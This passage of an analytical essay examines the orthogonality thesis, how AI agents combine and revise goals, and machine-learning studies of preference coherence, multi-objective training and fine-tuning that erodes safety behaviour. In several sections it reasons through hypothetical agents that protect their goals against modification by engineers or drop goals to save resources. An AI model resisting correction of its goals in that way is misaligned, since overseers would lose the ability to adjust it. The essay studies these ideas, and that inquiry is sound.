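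More limits make the problem harder. *Atomic Column Generation For Consensus Between Algorithms* (2025) describes it as weakly NP-hard with one limit, which roughly means that exact methods still work well when the quantities are small whole numbers. When the number of limits grows with the size of the problem, it becomes strongly NP-hard, and exact methods no longer work well even with small numbers. Ashvinkumar's method also works for several limits, but his bound on the running time grows quickly with each one. For an error of 10%, the bound includes a factor of a billion with limits on two resources, such as money and time, and a factor of 10⁴¹ with limits on ten. He didn't try to make these factors small, so better bounds may be possible.

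Another rule for combining goals makes two easy goals hard to pursue together. Bismuth and Segal-Halevi (2026), in *An Approximation Notion between P and FPTAS*, discuss dividing items of different sizes between two bins so that the smaller total is as large as possible. Suppose one bin supplies a paperclip factory and the other a stamp factory. The machine can serve either goal alone by putting everything in one bin, and it can maximise a weighted sum by putting everything in the bin whose goal has the greater weight. But maximising the lower of the two scores is NP-hard, though again there are good approximations. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) reports the same pattern for a class of planning problems in which actions have uncertain results.

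None of this refutes the strong form of the thesis. If aliens paid us to find the cheapest route under a time limit, we would face the same difficulty as a machine that wanted to find it for its own sake. But a set of goals can be hard to pursue even if each goal is easy on its own. Combining goals can also make them easier. If two goals give an agent equal and opposite stakes in a hard problem, the stakes cancel and the agent no longer needs to solve it.

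### Goals about the agent's own mind

Some goals concern the agent's own intelligence. Bostrom notes that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong adds that it's hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent. The desire can also be indirect, as when an agent wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. In another example, an agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. A Gödel statement is one that a given system of reasoning can't prove, so each improvement in the agent's reasoning would leave it with a new statement it couldn't prove.

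*Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis* argues that this exception is wider than Armstrong suggests, because it covers any goal that refers to even one component of the agent's thinking machinery. A commenter on the essay replied that the thesis is only that goals and intelligence *can* be independent in principle. That is a fair reply to the claim that the thesis is broken, but it doesn't settle how many goals the exception covers.

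The exception could matter more for goal sets, since only one goal has to be about the agent itself for it to apply. An engineer might want a machine to make paperclips and to use as little computing power as possible. The combination rule then determines whether the machine can stay intelligent. If saving computing power has strict priority, the machine has a reason to switch off most of its mind. If the saving is worth only five paperclips, and thinking hard produces a hundred, the machine will keep thinking.

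### Pairings that other agents make unstable

The agent's surroundings can also make it hard to keep a goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, consider an AI that can rewrite its own goals and partly show them to others. Suppose it promises Alice a reward for helping it. Alice doesn't help, because she knows that once she has, the AI will have no reason to give it to her. If the AI could visibly change its goals so that it would hate to break its word, Alice would believe the promise and both would gain.

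This can turn one terminal goal into several. In one of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each makes it binding by changing its own goals to weight paperclips and thumbtacks equally. Each expects this to produce more of its own product than it could get alone. The arrangement resembles Armstrong's merger, except that the agents stay separate and make the change themselves.

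Miller and his coauthors describe three kinds of surroundings. They accept that the thesis applies fully to an agent far more powerful than everyone else, which can ignore what others think. An agent with a few powerful neighbours will probably change some of its goals, and the changes will depend on its intelligence because a smarter agent understands bargaining better. In the third kind, agents with the same technology compete in a struggle where the slightest disadvantage is fatal and nobody can agree to compete less. Each agent has to keep giving up a little more of its original goals to seem a better ally, until its goals are almost entirely about influencing others. If the agents could agree on a limit, they might keep much more of their original goals.

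The paper uses "strong" and "weak" differently from Arbital. Its strong thesis is that more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment, and its weak thesis is that each such pair can occur together in at least one environment. Miller and colleagues say their examples count only against the strong thesis. The examples don't count against Armstrong's thesis either, because he claims only that such agents are possible, not that intelligence and goals can vary freely over time.

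So a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist among rivals, but it might not keep that goal. The argument assumes that the rivals can see at least part of its goals and that it can't fake a change in them. The paper supports this argument with stories and simple games, which give us reason to think that pressure to change goals is possible but don't show how strong it would be.

### Possible and likely

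The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of goals and capability could exist, not how often anyone will build them. A machine that valued a stamp at 0.3172 paperclips would be just as possible as one that valued it at 0.5, but an engineer typing in an exchange rate is much more likely to choose 0.5.

Bostrom doesn't treat all goals as equally likely. He thinks it would be easier to create an AI that counted grains of sand than one with humanlike values. Armstrong expects that whichever team builds the first AIs will use particular methods and probably aim at a narrow range of goals. For designers, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals. Tarsney (2025) says in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that training a very capable system "doesn't guarantee" it will have any particular final goals, which is compatible with some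 goals being very likely.

People sometimes reach a stronger conclusion by counting minds. Arbital points out that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, a claim that some mind has a certain property has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true. This count is some evidence that such a mind is possible, but it isn't proof. As the sceptic in the comments observed, there are infinitely many whole numbers, and none of them has two different prime factorisations. The count is also no evidence about what people will build, because engineers don't pick minds at random.

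To estimate what is likely, we need facts about how minds come to exist. *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) argues that an agent ready to serve any goal has to learn and store a great deal that is irrelevant to its current one, so systems trained for one reward tend to specialise. A commenter objected that the thesis never required one design to serve every goal. This is correct, but the extra learning and storage still give builders a reason to prefer specialists. A machine for making paperclips and stamps would fall between a specialist and an agent ready to serve any goal, since it would have to know about both wire and paper but could ignore almost everything else.

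*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that strange pairings of goals and capability are logically possible. But it argues that among agents that have to survive and compete, those whose goals naturally lead them to become more intelligent and keep their options open will tend to win. This is a claim about which agents will be common, so it is compatible with the weak form of the thesis.

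*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, calling the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. In living things, perception and reasoning evolved to serve survival, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to expect evolved creatures to have certain goals, but it is weaker evidence about machines that people design or train for other purposes. It also doesn't show that a highly intelligent machine with two odd goals is impossible.

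## Whether growing capability changes how goals fit together

On Bostrom's graph, an agent can move along the capability axis without changing its goals. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued in 2024 that growing intelligence tends to change an agent's goals, but doesn't lead every agent to the same ones. She calls this the *obliqueness thesis*. She rejects two views as extreme: the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, and the idea, which she draws from the philosopher Nick Land's talk of a "diagonal", that all agents converge on the same final goal as they become more intelligent.

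Taylor doesn't think that minds divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay fixed. She guesses very roughly that intelligence and values are three degrees off diagonal, but adds that it's unclear what question she is answering.

### From muddled goals to nearly coherent ones

Taylor argues that weak agents will tend to have incoherent values and strong agents nearly coherent ones. In a complicated world, no real computer could work out the expected utility of every possible action, so every real agent takes shortcuts. A weak agent's shortcuts are crude, and its choices probably won't fit any single utility function. A strong agent can compute better approximations, and it has a reason to remove inconsistencies that a money pump could exploit.

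If so, capability and goals don't vary independently. It would be awkward to give a weak agent perfectly coherent values, or a strong agent very incoherent ones, and the strong form of the thesis doesn't allow for this. Taylor thinks the argument casts doubt even on the weak form, because very incoherent values may limit how intelligent an agent can be.

Suppose a weak version of the paperclip-and-stamp machine uses a crude shortcut instead of a fixed exchange rate. It values a paperclip at two stamps in the morning, when it sorts paperclips, and a stamp at two paperclips in the afternoon, when it sorts stamps. A more capable version might notice the inconsistency and settle on one rate. Both versions have the same two goals but combine them differently.

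Both halves of the argument are open to question. A beginner at chess prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing, however inconsistent her moves are. Her ranking is coherent, but she lacks the skill to act on it. So whether weak agents have incoherent values depends on whether "values" means their ranking of outcomes or the pattern in their behavior. Taylor could reply that many weak agents have no separate ranking. The machine with two rates, for example, has no true rate stored somewhere that its shortcuts fail to follow.

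Bostrom sees no general reason for capable agents to remove every inconsistency. He discusses beliefs that break the rules of probability, which a clever bookmaker could exploit. An agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that never bets, loses little by keeping some incoherent beliefs and avoids the effort of correcting them. The same reasoning applies to preferences. We should expect capable agents to fix the inconsistencies that harm them, which might leave many others in place.

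### Which weights would it settle on?

A defender of orthogonality could accept Taylor's argument and reply that coherence constrains only the form of an agent's goals. A machine that maximises 2*p* + *s* is as coherent as one that maximises *p* + 2*s*, or one that maximises only badges. Taylor agrees that the axioms do not determine which utility function an agent has, and uses this point herself against the view that all agents converge. But she denies that it is enough to establish orthogonality.

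The reply is right that coherent agents can want almost anything, but that isn't enough to predict where a particular agent will end up. The machine with two rates has to settle on one, and no axiom determines which. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which item's value we average. If we average the value of a paperclip, which is two stamps in the morning and half a stamp in the afternoon, we get 1.25 stamps, so with 100 units of material the machine would make 100 paperclips. If we instead average the value of a stamp, which is half a paperclip in the morning and two in the afternoon, we get 1.25 paperclips, so the machine would make 100 stamps.

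We could avoid this by multiplying the two rates and taking the square root, which makes a paperclip worth one stamp and leaves the machine indifferent about which to make. The machine could also keep whichever rate it used first. Each method gives a coherent machine, so a small accident could decide whether it makes 100 paperclips or 100 stamps. Taylor is right that the machine's goals change as it becomes coherent, but the defender is also right that coherence doesn't determine what they change into.

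### When learning changes the concepts

Taylor also argues that learning changes the concepts an agent uses to state its goals. A goal refers to things that the agent believes exist, and more intelligent agents tend to replace their picture of the world with a more realistic one. They then have to restate their old goals in new terms. Researchers have proposed general ways to do this, but Taylor finds them unsatisfying. If no method preserves the old goals exactly, learning will change them.

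Suppose the machine learned what stamps were when every stamp was a piece of gummed paper that paid for postage. Post offices then start selling digital codes that pay for postage. The machine's original goal doesn't settle whether the codes are stamps, because every earlier stamp was both made of paper and valid for postage. The answer also affects its other goal. The machine that maximises 2√*p* + √*s* used to make 80 paperclips and 20 stamps from 100 units of material. If codes count as stamps and use no material, it can put all 100 units into paperclips.

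Learning can change how many goals an agent has. Someone who wants jade for its own sake may discover that the word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. She then has to decide whether she wants both and, if so, how much of one would make up for losing some of the other.

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent might rewrite its goals so that they still apply when its picture of the world changes. People often seem to manage this easily. In an online discussion, one commenter pointed out that physics students don't usually change their taste in art or lose interest in sex after a course on quantum mechanics. Another replied that gaining or losing belief in an all-powerful God can change a person's goals a great deal. The difference seems to be whether the things the person cares about still exist in the new picture. Paintings still exist under quantum mechanics, but someone who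 wanted above all to please God can't carry on as before after deciding that there is no God.

Taylor adds that an agent's beliefs and values can't be separated by looking at its choices. Suppose one machine thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely and values stamps the same in either. Another thinks rain is twice as likely as sunshine, but values stamps half as much when it rains. The two make the same choices, because the higher probability cancels out the lower value. Beliefs clearly depend on intelligence, so Taylor doubts that values are independent of it. She considers this argument weaker than the one from coherence. Someone could object that values resemble only those beliefs that further thinking wouldn't change.

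### Why an agent might keep its goals

An agent that can rewrite its own goals usually has a reason not to. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximiser wondering whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can compare the two only by the standard of its present goal, so it asks which would lead to more paperclips. In most situations, the answer is to keep the goal it has. Bostrom calls this motive "goal-content integrity" and applies it only to final goals.

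The same reasoning gives a machine a reason to keep a fixed rule for combining its goals. Suppose the machine that maximises 2*p* + *s* considers switching to *p* + 2*s*. If it keeps its rule, it will make 100 paperclips, which score 200. If it switches, it will make 100 stamps, which score only 100 by its present rule, so it keeps the rule. A machine that already maximised *p* + 2*s* would refuse the opposite change for the same reason.

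A machine with no exchange rate between its goals may have no reason to resist being given one. Suppose it expects to make 50 paperclips and 50 stamps, and an engineer offers to install the rule 2*p* + *s*, which would lead it to make 100 paperclips and no stamps. The machine doesn't rank these outcomes, so its goals give it no reason to accept or refuse. It would still refuse to become a machine that wanted only badges, because it would then make neither paperclips nor stamps. Once the engineer has installed a rule, the machine will protect it, so anyone who reached the machine first could set the weights on its goals for good.

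The machine with separate morning and afternoon rates has a similar weakness. It would prefer to make its current rate permanent, so its final weights could depend on the time of day when it learned to edit its own code.

Even an agent with a fixed goal can have reason to replace it. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser, reads its code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it obeys, its captor will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser adopts the new goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

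The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips and switch goals. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. But Häggström admits this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

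The circularity limits the argument. An agent that judges every change by its present goals will usually keep them, but some changes may happen without any such judgement. The machine that has to decide whether digital codes are stamps can't use its stamp goal to decide, because the meaning of that goal is in doubt.

### Goals that cost too much to store

An agent may also drop a goal to save resources. Bostrom points out that part of a utility function takes storage and processing, so the agent has an instrumental reason to delete that part if it is very unlikely to make a difference.

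Suppose the machine that maximises 2*p* + *s* has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the press that makes three stamps from each unit of material. Without the press, it never makes stamps. With the press and 100 units, it would score 300 by making stamps instead of 200 by making paperclips. The expected gain from keeping the stamp goal is therefore a thousandth of 100 points, or 0.1 points. If storing the goal uses up one unit of material, the machine makes one fewer paperclip and loses 2 points. Under its current goals, it should therefore drop the stamp goal.

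The machine that maximises 2√*p* + √*s* should not delete its stamp goal, which affects how it divides its material every time. Without that goal, it would make 100 paperclips and score 20 instead of 22.4, whereas giving up a unit of material to keep the goal lowers its score by only about 0.1. So how safe a goal is from deletion depends partly on the rule for combining goals.

A goal that rarely matters can still be worth keeping if enough is at stake when it does. If the stamp goal would gain the first machine 100,000 points in that one-in-a-thousand case, keeping it would be worth 100 points on average.

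Greater capability could make an agent more or less likely to keep an additional goal. A more capable agent may have so much memory that storing another goal uses almost none of it. But it may also predict more confidently that a goal will never matter, which makes the goal less worth keeping.

### Does competition favour intelligence for its own sake?

An agent that protects its goals can still lose to agents with different ones. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that competition favours agents that value intelligence itself. The essay disputes that a mind that keeps improving itself will stay bound to a simple goal left over from training. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would have to keep a clear idea of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, keep treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that it had this goal by accident, and turn down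 changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that wanted only to become more capable would not have these disadvantages.

The essay doesn't estimate the size of these disadvantages, but even small ones could matter over a long competition. Suppose both agents start at the same size and grow exponentially, but the maximiser's growth rate is 1% lower. When its rival has doubled in size ten times, the maximiser is about 93% as large as the rival. After 100 doublings, it is half as large.

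However, as the essay concedes, an agent can pursue intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser could devote all its resources to becoming more capable and start making paperclips only once the competition was over. Competition seems to favour patience more clearly than it favours any particular final goal.

One commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence at all. Ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings, and small programs that copied themselves using few resources and picked up useful techniques from each other might outcompete a few very intelligent agents. The essay's author replied that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This reply works well for ants but is less convincing for programs that could adapt as fast as people changed their environment.

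The author thinks the crux is a different objection, that one agent, whatever its goal, might win so completely that competition ends. The author replies that even an agent without rivals would have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for unfamiliar threats, and that intelligence would help with all of these. A commenter suggests that staying in control might not be so hard, because the largest organisations on Earth seem to control a growing share of its resources. The author answers that Rome and the British Empire dominated their worlds for a time but didn't escape the pressure to adapt. These examples suggest that a ruler needs intelligence to stay in power, but not that it must want intelligence for its own sake.

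The essay relies on analogies with evolution and human history rather than experiments. It lists findings that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models preserving their literal training targets while their picture of the world changes, or agents aiming at intelligence routinely losing to agents with narrow goals in complex environments.

### A limited number of end points

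Häggström pictures these disagreements using an idea he credits to Stuart Armstrong: an agent's changing final goal traces a path through the space of possible goals, and we can ask where such paths can end. If the orthogonality thesis is right, most points are possible end points. At the other extreme there is only one, the goal that an objectively true morality prescribes. That would require such a morality to exist, every sufficiently intelligent agent to be able to discover it, and the discovery to compel the agent to act on it. Häggström is sceptical that all three hold.

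Between these extremes, there might be a limited set of end points, each attracting agents that start near it. Designers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but their choices would still matter. They would need to find out which end points were good and start the AI close enough to a good one.

For an agent with several goals, a point in this space must include the weights as well as the goals. The machine that deletes its stamp goal to save material reaches the same end point as a machine that wanted only paperclips from the start. The machine with two rates could reach any of several end points. Both examples show how there could be fewer end points than starting points, though neither suggests that all agents end up in the same place.

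### Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

Researchers can partly test Taylor's claim that capability brings coherence. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models to choose between two possible events at a time, drawn from 500 short descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each pair several times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each option.

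They then looked for scores that would explain the answers. Their method gives each outcome an average utility and an amount of random variation. Suppose outcomes X, Y and Z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a variance of one half each. The method then predicts that a model will choose X over Y about 84% of the time, Y over Z about 84%, and X over Z about 98%. If the model chose X over Y and Y over Z that often but X over Z only half the time, no such scores would fit its answers well.

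Mazeika and colleagues found that giving each outcome a single utility score predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Larger models also had more definite preferences and fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The team concludes that value systems emerge "in a meaningful sense" as models grow.

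The design leaves room for doubt about that conclusion. Models could not answer that they were unable to rank two outcomes, so a machine with unranked goals that always picked the option that came first in the alphabet would seem to have complete preferences without a single cycle. Averaging over the two orders in which the options appear also makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent, because it chooses each outcome half the time. Larger models may therefore seem more decisive partly because their answers depend more on what the options are than on which comes first.

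The answers are also statements about preferences, and their consistency doesn't by itself show that a model wants anything. If a program ranked the descriptions by how pleasant their words sounded, its rankings would have no cycles either. Biases copied from training data can also be consistent. If the training text usually praised parrots more than goldfish and goldfish more than wasps, a model that copied this bias would rank all three consistently. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on the same method, nevertheless describes the finding as a fundamental challenge to the assumption that models merely reflect biases in their training data.

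### Whether larger models make more consistent mistakes

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models fail in the same way each time or unpredictably. It splits a model's error into bias, which is how far its average result is from the target, and variance, which is how much its results differ from one another. It defines "error-incoherence" as the share of the total error that comes from variance.

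Suppose the owners of three machines each want exactly ten paperclips, and we measure error as the squared distance from ten. The second and third machines each have two possible results, which occur equally often.

| Paperclips made | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 or 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 or 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

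The first machine behaves as if it had the wrong target, while the second is right on average but unreliable.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models of several sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. The researchers generally took at least 30 samples per question.

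The clearest result was that the longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were markedly more incoherent than the shorter ones but about as accurate. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample.

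The results for model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right objective before they learned to pursue it steadily.

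The measure can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose a model's code passes a certain test 10% of the time. If a failure counts as an error of 1, the model's total error is 0.9, of which 0.81 is bias and 0.09 is variance. Its incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is 0.1. A better model that passes 90% of the time has a total error of 0.1, but 0.09 of that is variance, so its incoherence is 0.9. Rare failures count as incoherent almost by definition, which may explain some of the results for model size. This doesn't explain the results for reasoning length, because models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest.

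Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AIs' failures at difficult tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they chose tasks where the correct result was clear and where they believed training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that if training rewarded the wrong thing, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improved.

### Why the two results are compatible

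Mazeika and colleagues found larger models more coherent, meaning that their choices were more consistent with one another. Hägele and colleagues sometimes found larger models less coherent, but they used the word differently, comparing a model's repeated attempts with a target the researchers had set.

An agent can do well on either measure and badly on the other. A machine that ranked every outcome by 2*p* + *s* would have coherent preferences, but its errors would be incoherent if it were so clumsy that it made a different number of paperclips on every attempt. The machine that let its three goals vote on boxes would have no variance in its choices if it made them the same way every time, but its preferences would still form a cycle.

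The tasks also differed in length. Choosing between "A" and "B" takes one step, while repairing software can take many, and the second study found that errors became less consistent as models took more steps. A model could therefore give a stable ranking when asked but stop following it during a long task. To test this, researchers could ask a model to rank some outcomes, give it a long task that could end in any of them, and count how often it reached one when it could have reached another it had ranked higher.

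## How training gives a model several goals, and how they interfere

A model can behave exactly as if it had a terminal goal that it doesn't have. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison. Its terminal goal might be that nobody comes to harm. Or its goal might be to get high marks from the people who rate its answers, and it refuses only because refusing earns them. Or it might have no goals, and have learned only that a refusal usually follows such a question. The refusal looks the same in each case, so we can't tell from it what terminal goals the chatbot has, or whether it has any.

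Training acts on behaviour, so it can't distinguish between these chatbots either. When machine-learning researchers train a model on several "objectives", each objective is a score they want to raise. A model can score well on helpfulness and harmlessness without having either as a terminal goal. The experiments below measure scores, ratings and answers, so they are indirect evidence about goals.

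### One network, several objectives

A language model is a network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it on an objective, a computer works out how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the model's score on that objective. The resulting list of numbers, one per parameter, is called the gradient, and it gives the direction in which the score changes fastest. The computer moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that improves the score, then repeats this with new examples.

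Trainers often combine several objectives by adding them up. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard formula for training on human preferences, in which each answer's total is a weighted sum of its scores on the objectives. The further one answer's total is above another's, the more likely people should be to prefer it.

Suppose one answer scores 2 points higher than another on helpfulness but 1 point lower on harmlessness. If the two scores are weighted equally, its combined score is 0.5 higher, and the formula predicts that people would prefer it about 62% of the time. If helpfulness gets a quarter of the weight and harmlessness three quarters, its combined score is 0.25 lower, and the predicted rate drops to about 44%.

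These weights are the trainers' combination rule, and training favours answers with high totals. But training doesn't store the weights anywhere in the model, and the habits it produces might imply quite different weights on questions unlike those in training.

### When two objectives pull apart

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define two objectives as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between their gradients is negative, meaning the angle is more than 90 degrees. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

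Suppose a version of the paperclip-and-stamp machine has only two parameters. Its paperclip score improves fastest if they change by (3, 4), and its stamp score improves fastest if they change by (0, −1). To find the cosine between these two vectors, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results, 3 × 0 + 4 × (−1) = −4, then divide by the vectors' lengths, 5 and 1. The cosine is −0.8, and because it is negative, the objectives conflict.

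Adding the two directions gives a step of (3, 3). We can use the same multiplying and adding to find how a small step in this direction changes each score. The paperclip score changes in proportion to 3 × 3 + 4 × 3 = 21, and the stamp score in proportion to 0 × 3 + (−1) × 3 = −3, so the machine gets better at paperclips and worse at stamps.

Gradient surgery removes the part of each direction that opposes the other. The paperclip direction becomes (3, 0), the stamp direction becomes (0.48, −0.36), and their sum is (3.48, −0.36). Following this sum improves both scores, paperclips by 9 and stamps by 0.36, but the total gain is 9.36, compared with 18 for the plain sum.

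Conflict between gradients isn't always a problem. Yu and colleagues point out that averaging the gradients is right if the aim is a high total score. They think conflict does harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the scores curve sharply. A gradient gives a straight-line estimate of how a step will change a score. Where the score curves, that estimate can overstate the gain on the dominant objective and understate the loss on the other. Gradient surgery improved performance on a set of reinforcement-learning tasks by more than 30 percentage points over earlier approaches.

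Surgery also changes how the objectives trade off. Suppose the two directions are (0, 6) and (0, −4). Their sum is (0, 2), so training follows the stronger objective, just as a merged agent with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on opposite goals acts on the first. Surgery would reduce both directions to zero, and the machine would stop learning. Yu and colleagues prove that with two well-behaved objectives, their method either reaches the best total or stops where the two directions are exactly opposed. They add that exact opposition is unlikely in practice, because training estimates gradients from small, noisy samples.

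### Keeping each objective in its own directions

Developers usually train a language model in stages. The model first learns general abilities, and in later stages it learns to refuse harmful requests. The later training can damage the earlier abilities, an effect researchers call the alignment tax.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this tax in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. They computed gradients on small sets of general tasks, such as reasoning and coding, and removed any part of each safety gradient that lay along the directions of those gradients. They recomputed these directions periodically because they shift as the model learns. The average gain across safety and ability tests rose from about 34% to 43% on Qwen2.5-7B and from about 20% to 33% on Llama3.1-8B. They don't claim that gradient interference explains the whole tax. Badly chosen data or a model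 that refuses too readily could also contribute.

Removing the conflicting part of a gradient can remove much of what the model would have learned from it. With a cosine of −0.8, 60% of the gradient's length remains, but with a cosine of −0.99 only 14% does. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes this problem in safety training for reasoning models and proposes choosing training examples that conflict as little as possible, so that less of the safety gradient is lost.

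OrthAlign handles several preferences one after another. In the main experiments, Lin, Xu and colleagues trained models first to be harmless, then helpful, then truthful. After the first stage, a standard piece of linear algebra splits the change in the parameters into directions, ordered by how strongly each affects the model's behaviour. The method then confines the next stage to directions that barely matter for harmlessness. These were the results for one Llama-3 model:

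| Training method | Harmless | Helpful | Truthful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.73 | 50.00 | 53.41 | 50.04 |
| Ordinary preference training | 52.69 | 70.93 | 67.03 | 63.55 |
| Best rival method on average | 80.57 | 71.92 | 63.87 | 72.12 |
| OrthAlign | 87.30 | 71.57 | 66.58 | 75.15 |

OrthAlign has the best average, and most of its lead over the next-best method comes from harmlessness. It is slightly behind that method on helpfulness and slightly behind ordinary training on truthfulness. We might expect this from a method that protects whatever the model learned first. The order of training works like a mild priority rule, because training on each later objective can use only the directions that are left.

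Another experiment varied how many directions the method used. As the number rose from 12 to 26, harmlessness fell from about 94% to 81%, while helpfulness hardly changed from 14 directions upwards. So even this method requires a choice about how to balance the objectives. Lin and colleagues choose by testing, using as many directions as they can without moving the harmlessness score beyond a set tolerance.

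### Why perpendicular gradients are not independent goals

A gradient describes only the effect of a small change to the model's current parameters, so two objectives can have perpendicular gradients at the start of training and still interfere badly later.

Suppose that a model's safety depends only on its second parameter, and that the damage is the square of that parameter's distance from zero. Training on a harmless new task at first changes only the first parameter, so it seems safe. But the further the first parameter moves, the faster training moves the second. If the first moves at a constant speed of 1, and the second moves at a speed equal to the distance the first has travelled, then after time *t* the second has moved *t*²/2 from zero. The damage is the square of that, *t*⁴/4, so training for twice as long does sixteen times the damage.

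Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove that something like this happens in general if three conditions hold. Safety must depend on a few very sensitive directions, training on the new task must at first avoid them, and the curvature of the task's score must bend the model's path towards them. The damage early in training then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. This could explain why training on innocent material such as maths problems can weaken a model's safety behaviour. The weakening is puzzling because we would expect a random step to do almost no damage. If there were a thousand sensitive directions among a billion parameters, only about a millionth of the step's squared length would lie in them.

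The proof makes the idealised assumption that the original model matches its developer's safety objectives perfectly, although Springer and colleagues say weaker assumptions would do. The third condition must also hold for the model in question, and the theorem doesn't establish how often it does. But the result is a good reason not to trust a single measurement of the angle. Recomputing the directions during training, as Sun and colleagues did, should help, though drift can still occur between measurements.

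According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), conflict between gradients is enough for training to damage safety but isn't necessary, because datasets without it caused comparable damage. On this account, the model keeps its internal representation of what is harmful, but training disturbs later parts of the network, which determine whether that representation leads to a refusal. A model might therefore still represent a request as harmful and comply anyway.

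Perpendicular directions don't necessarily separate the content of what a model has learned. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested this with an image generator in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*. They trained 30 small add-on modules, called adapters, each for one concept, and combined them in pairs. One method simply added the adapters' outputs. Another made the outputs exactly perpendicular by giving each adapter its own share of the numbers to write to. The perpendicular adapters didn't keep the concepts any more distinct. Viewers preferred the images from simple addition 81% of the time, apparently because the picture quality was better.

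*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) found that adapters can also come out nearly perpendicular without being trained to, and it treated whether they interfered in use as a separate question. These studies concern add-on modules, which may behave differently from values spread through a whole network.

Two goals wouldn't be independent in the senses discussed earlier even if the network kept them completely and permanently separate. A machine could use half its parameters for paperclips and the other half for stamps, but the two goals would still compete for the same limited material. Training on two objectives also doesn't guarantee two goals. A model with a single habit of giving people whatever they seem to want might score well on both helpfulness and honesty until someone wanted flattery, when the same habit would make it dishonest.

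### Models that confuse kinds of good

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models distinguish moral goodness from grammatical goodness. They wrote 17 sentences describing actions that ranged from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Then they asked people and models to rate the sentences for morality and for grammar.

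People's two ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

Moral content distorted the models' grammar ratings, but grammar did not affect their moral ratings, which closely matched people's. Moral content also distorted their judgments of economic value. In a second set of sentences, each action had an object such as a watch or a clock in the background. Qwen's estimates of economic value correlated with the morality of the action at 0.73, far more closely than with the object's cost.

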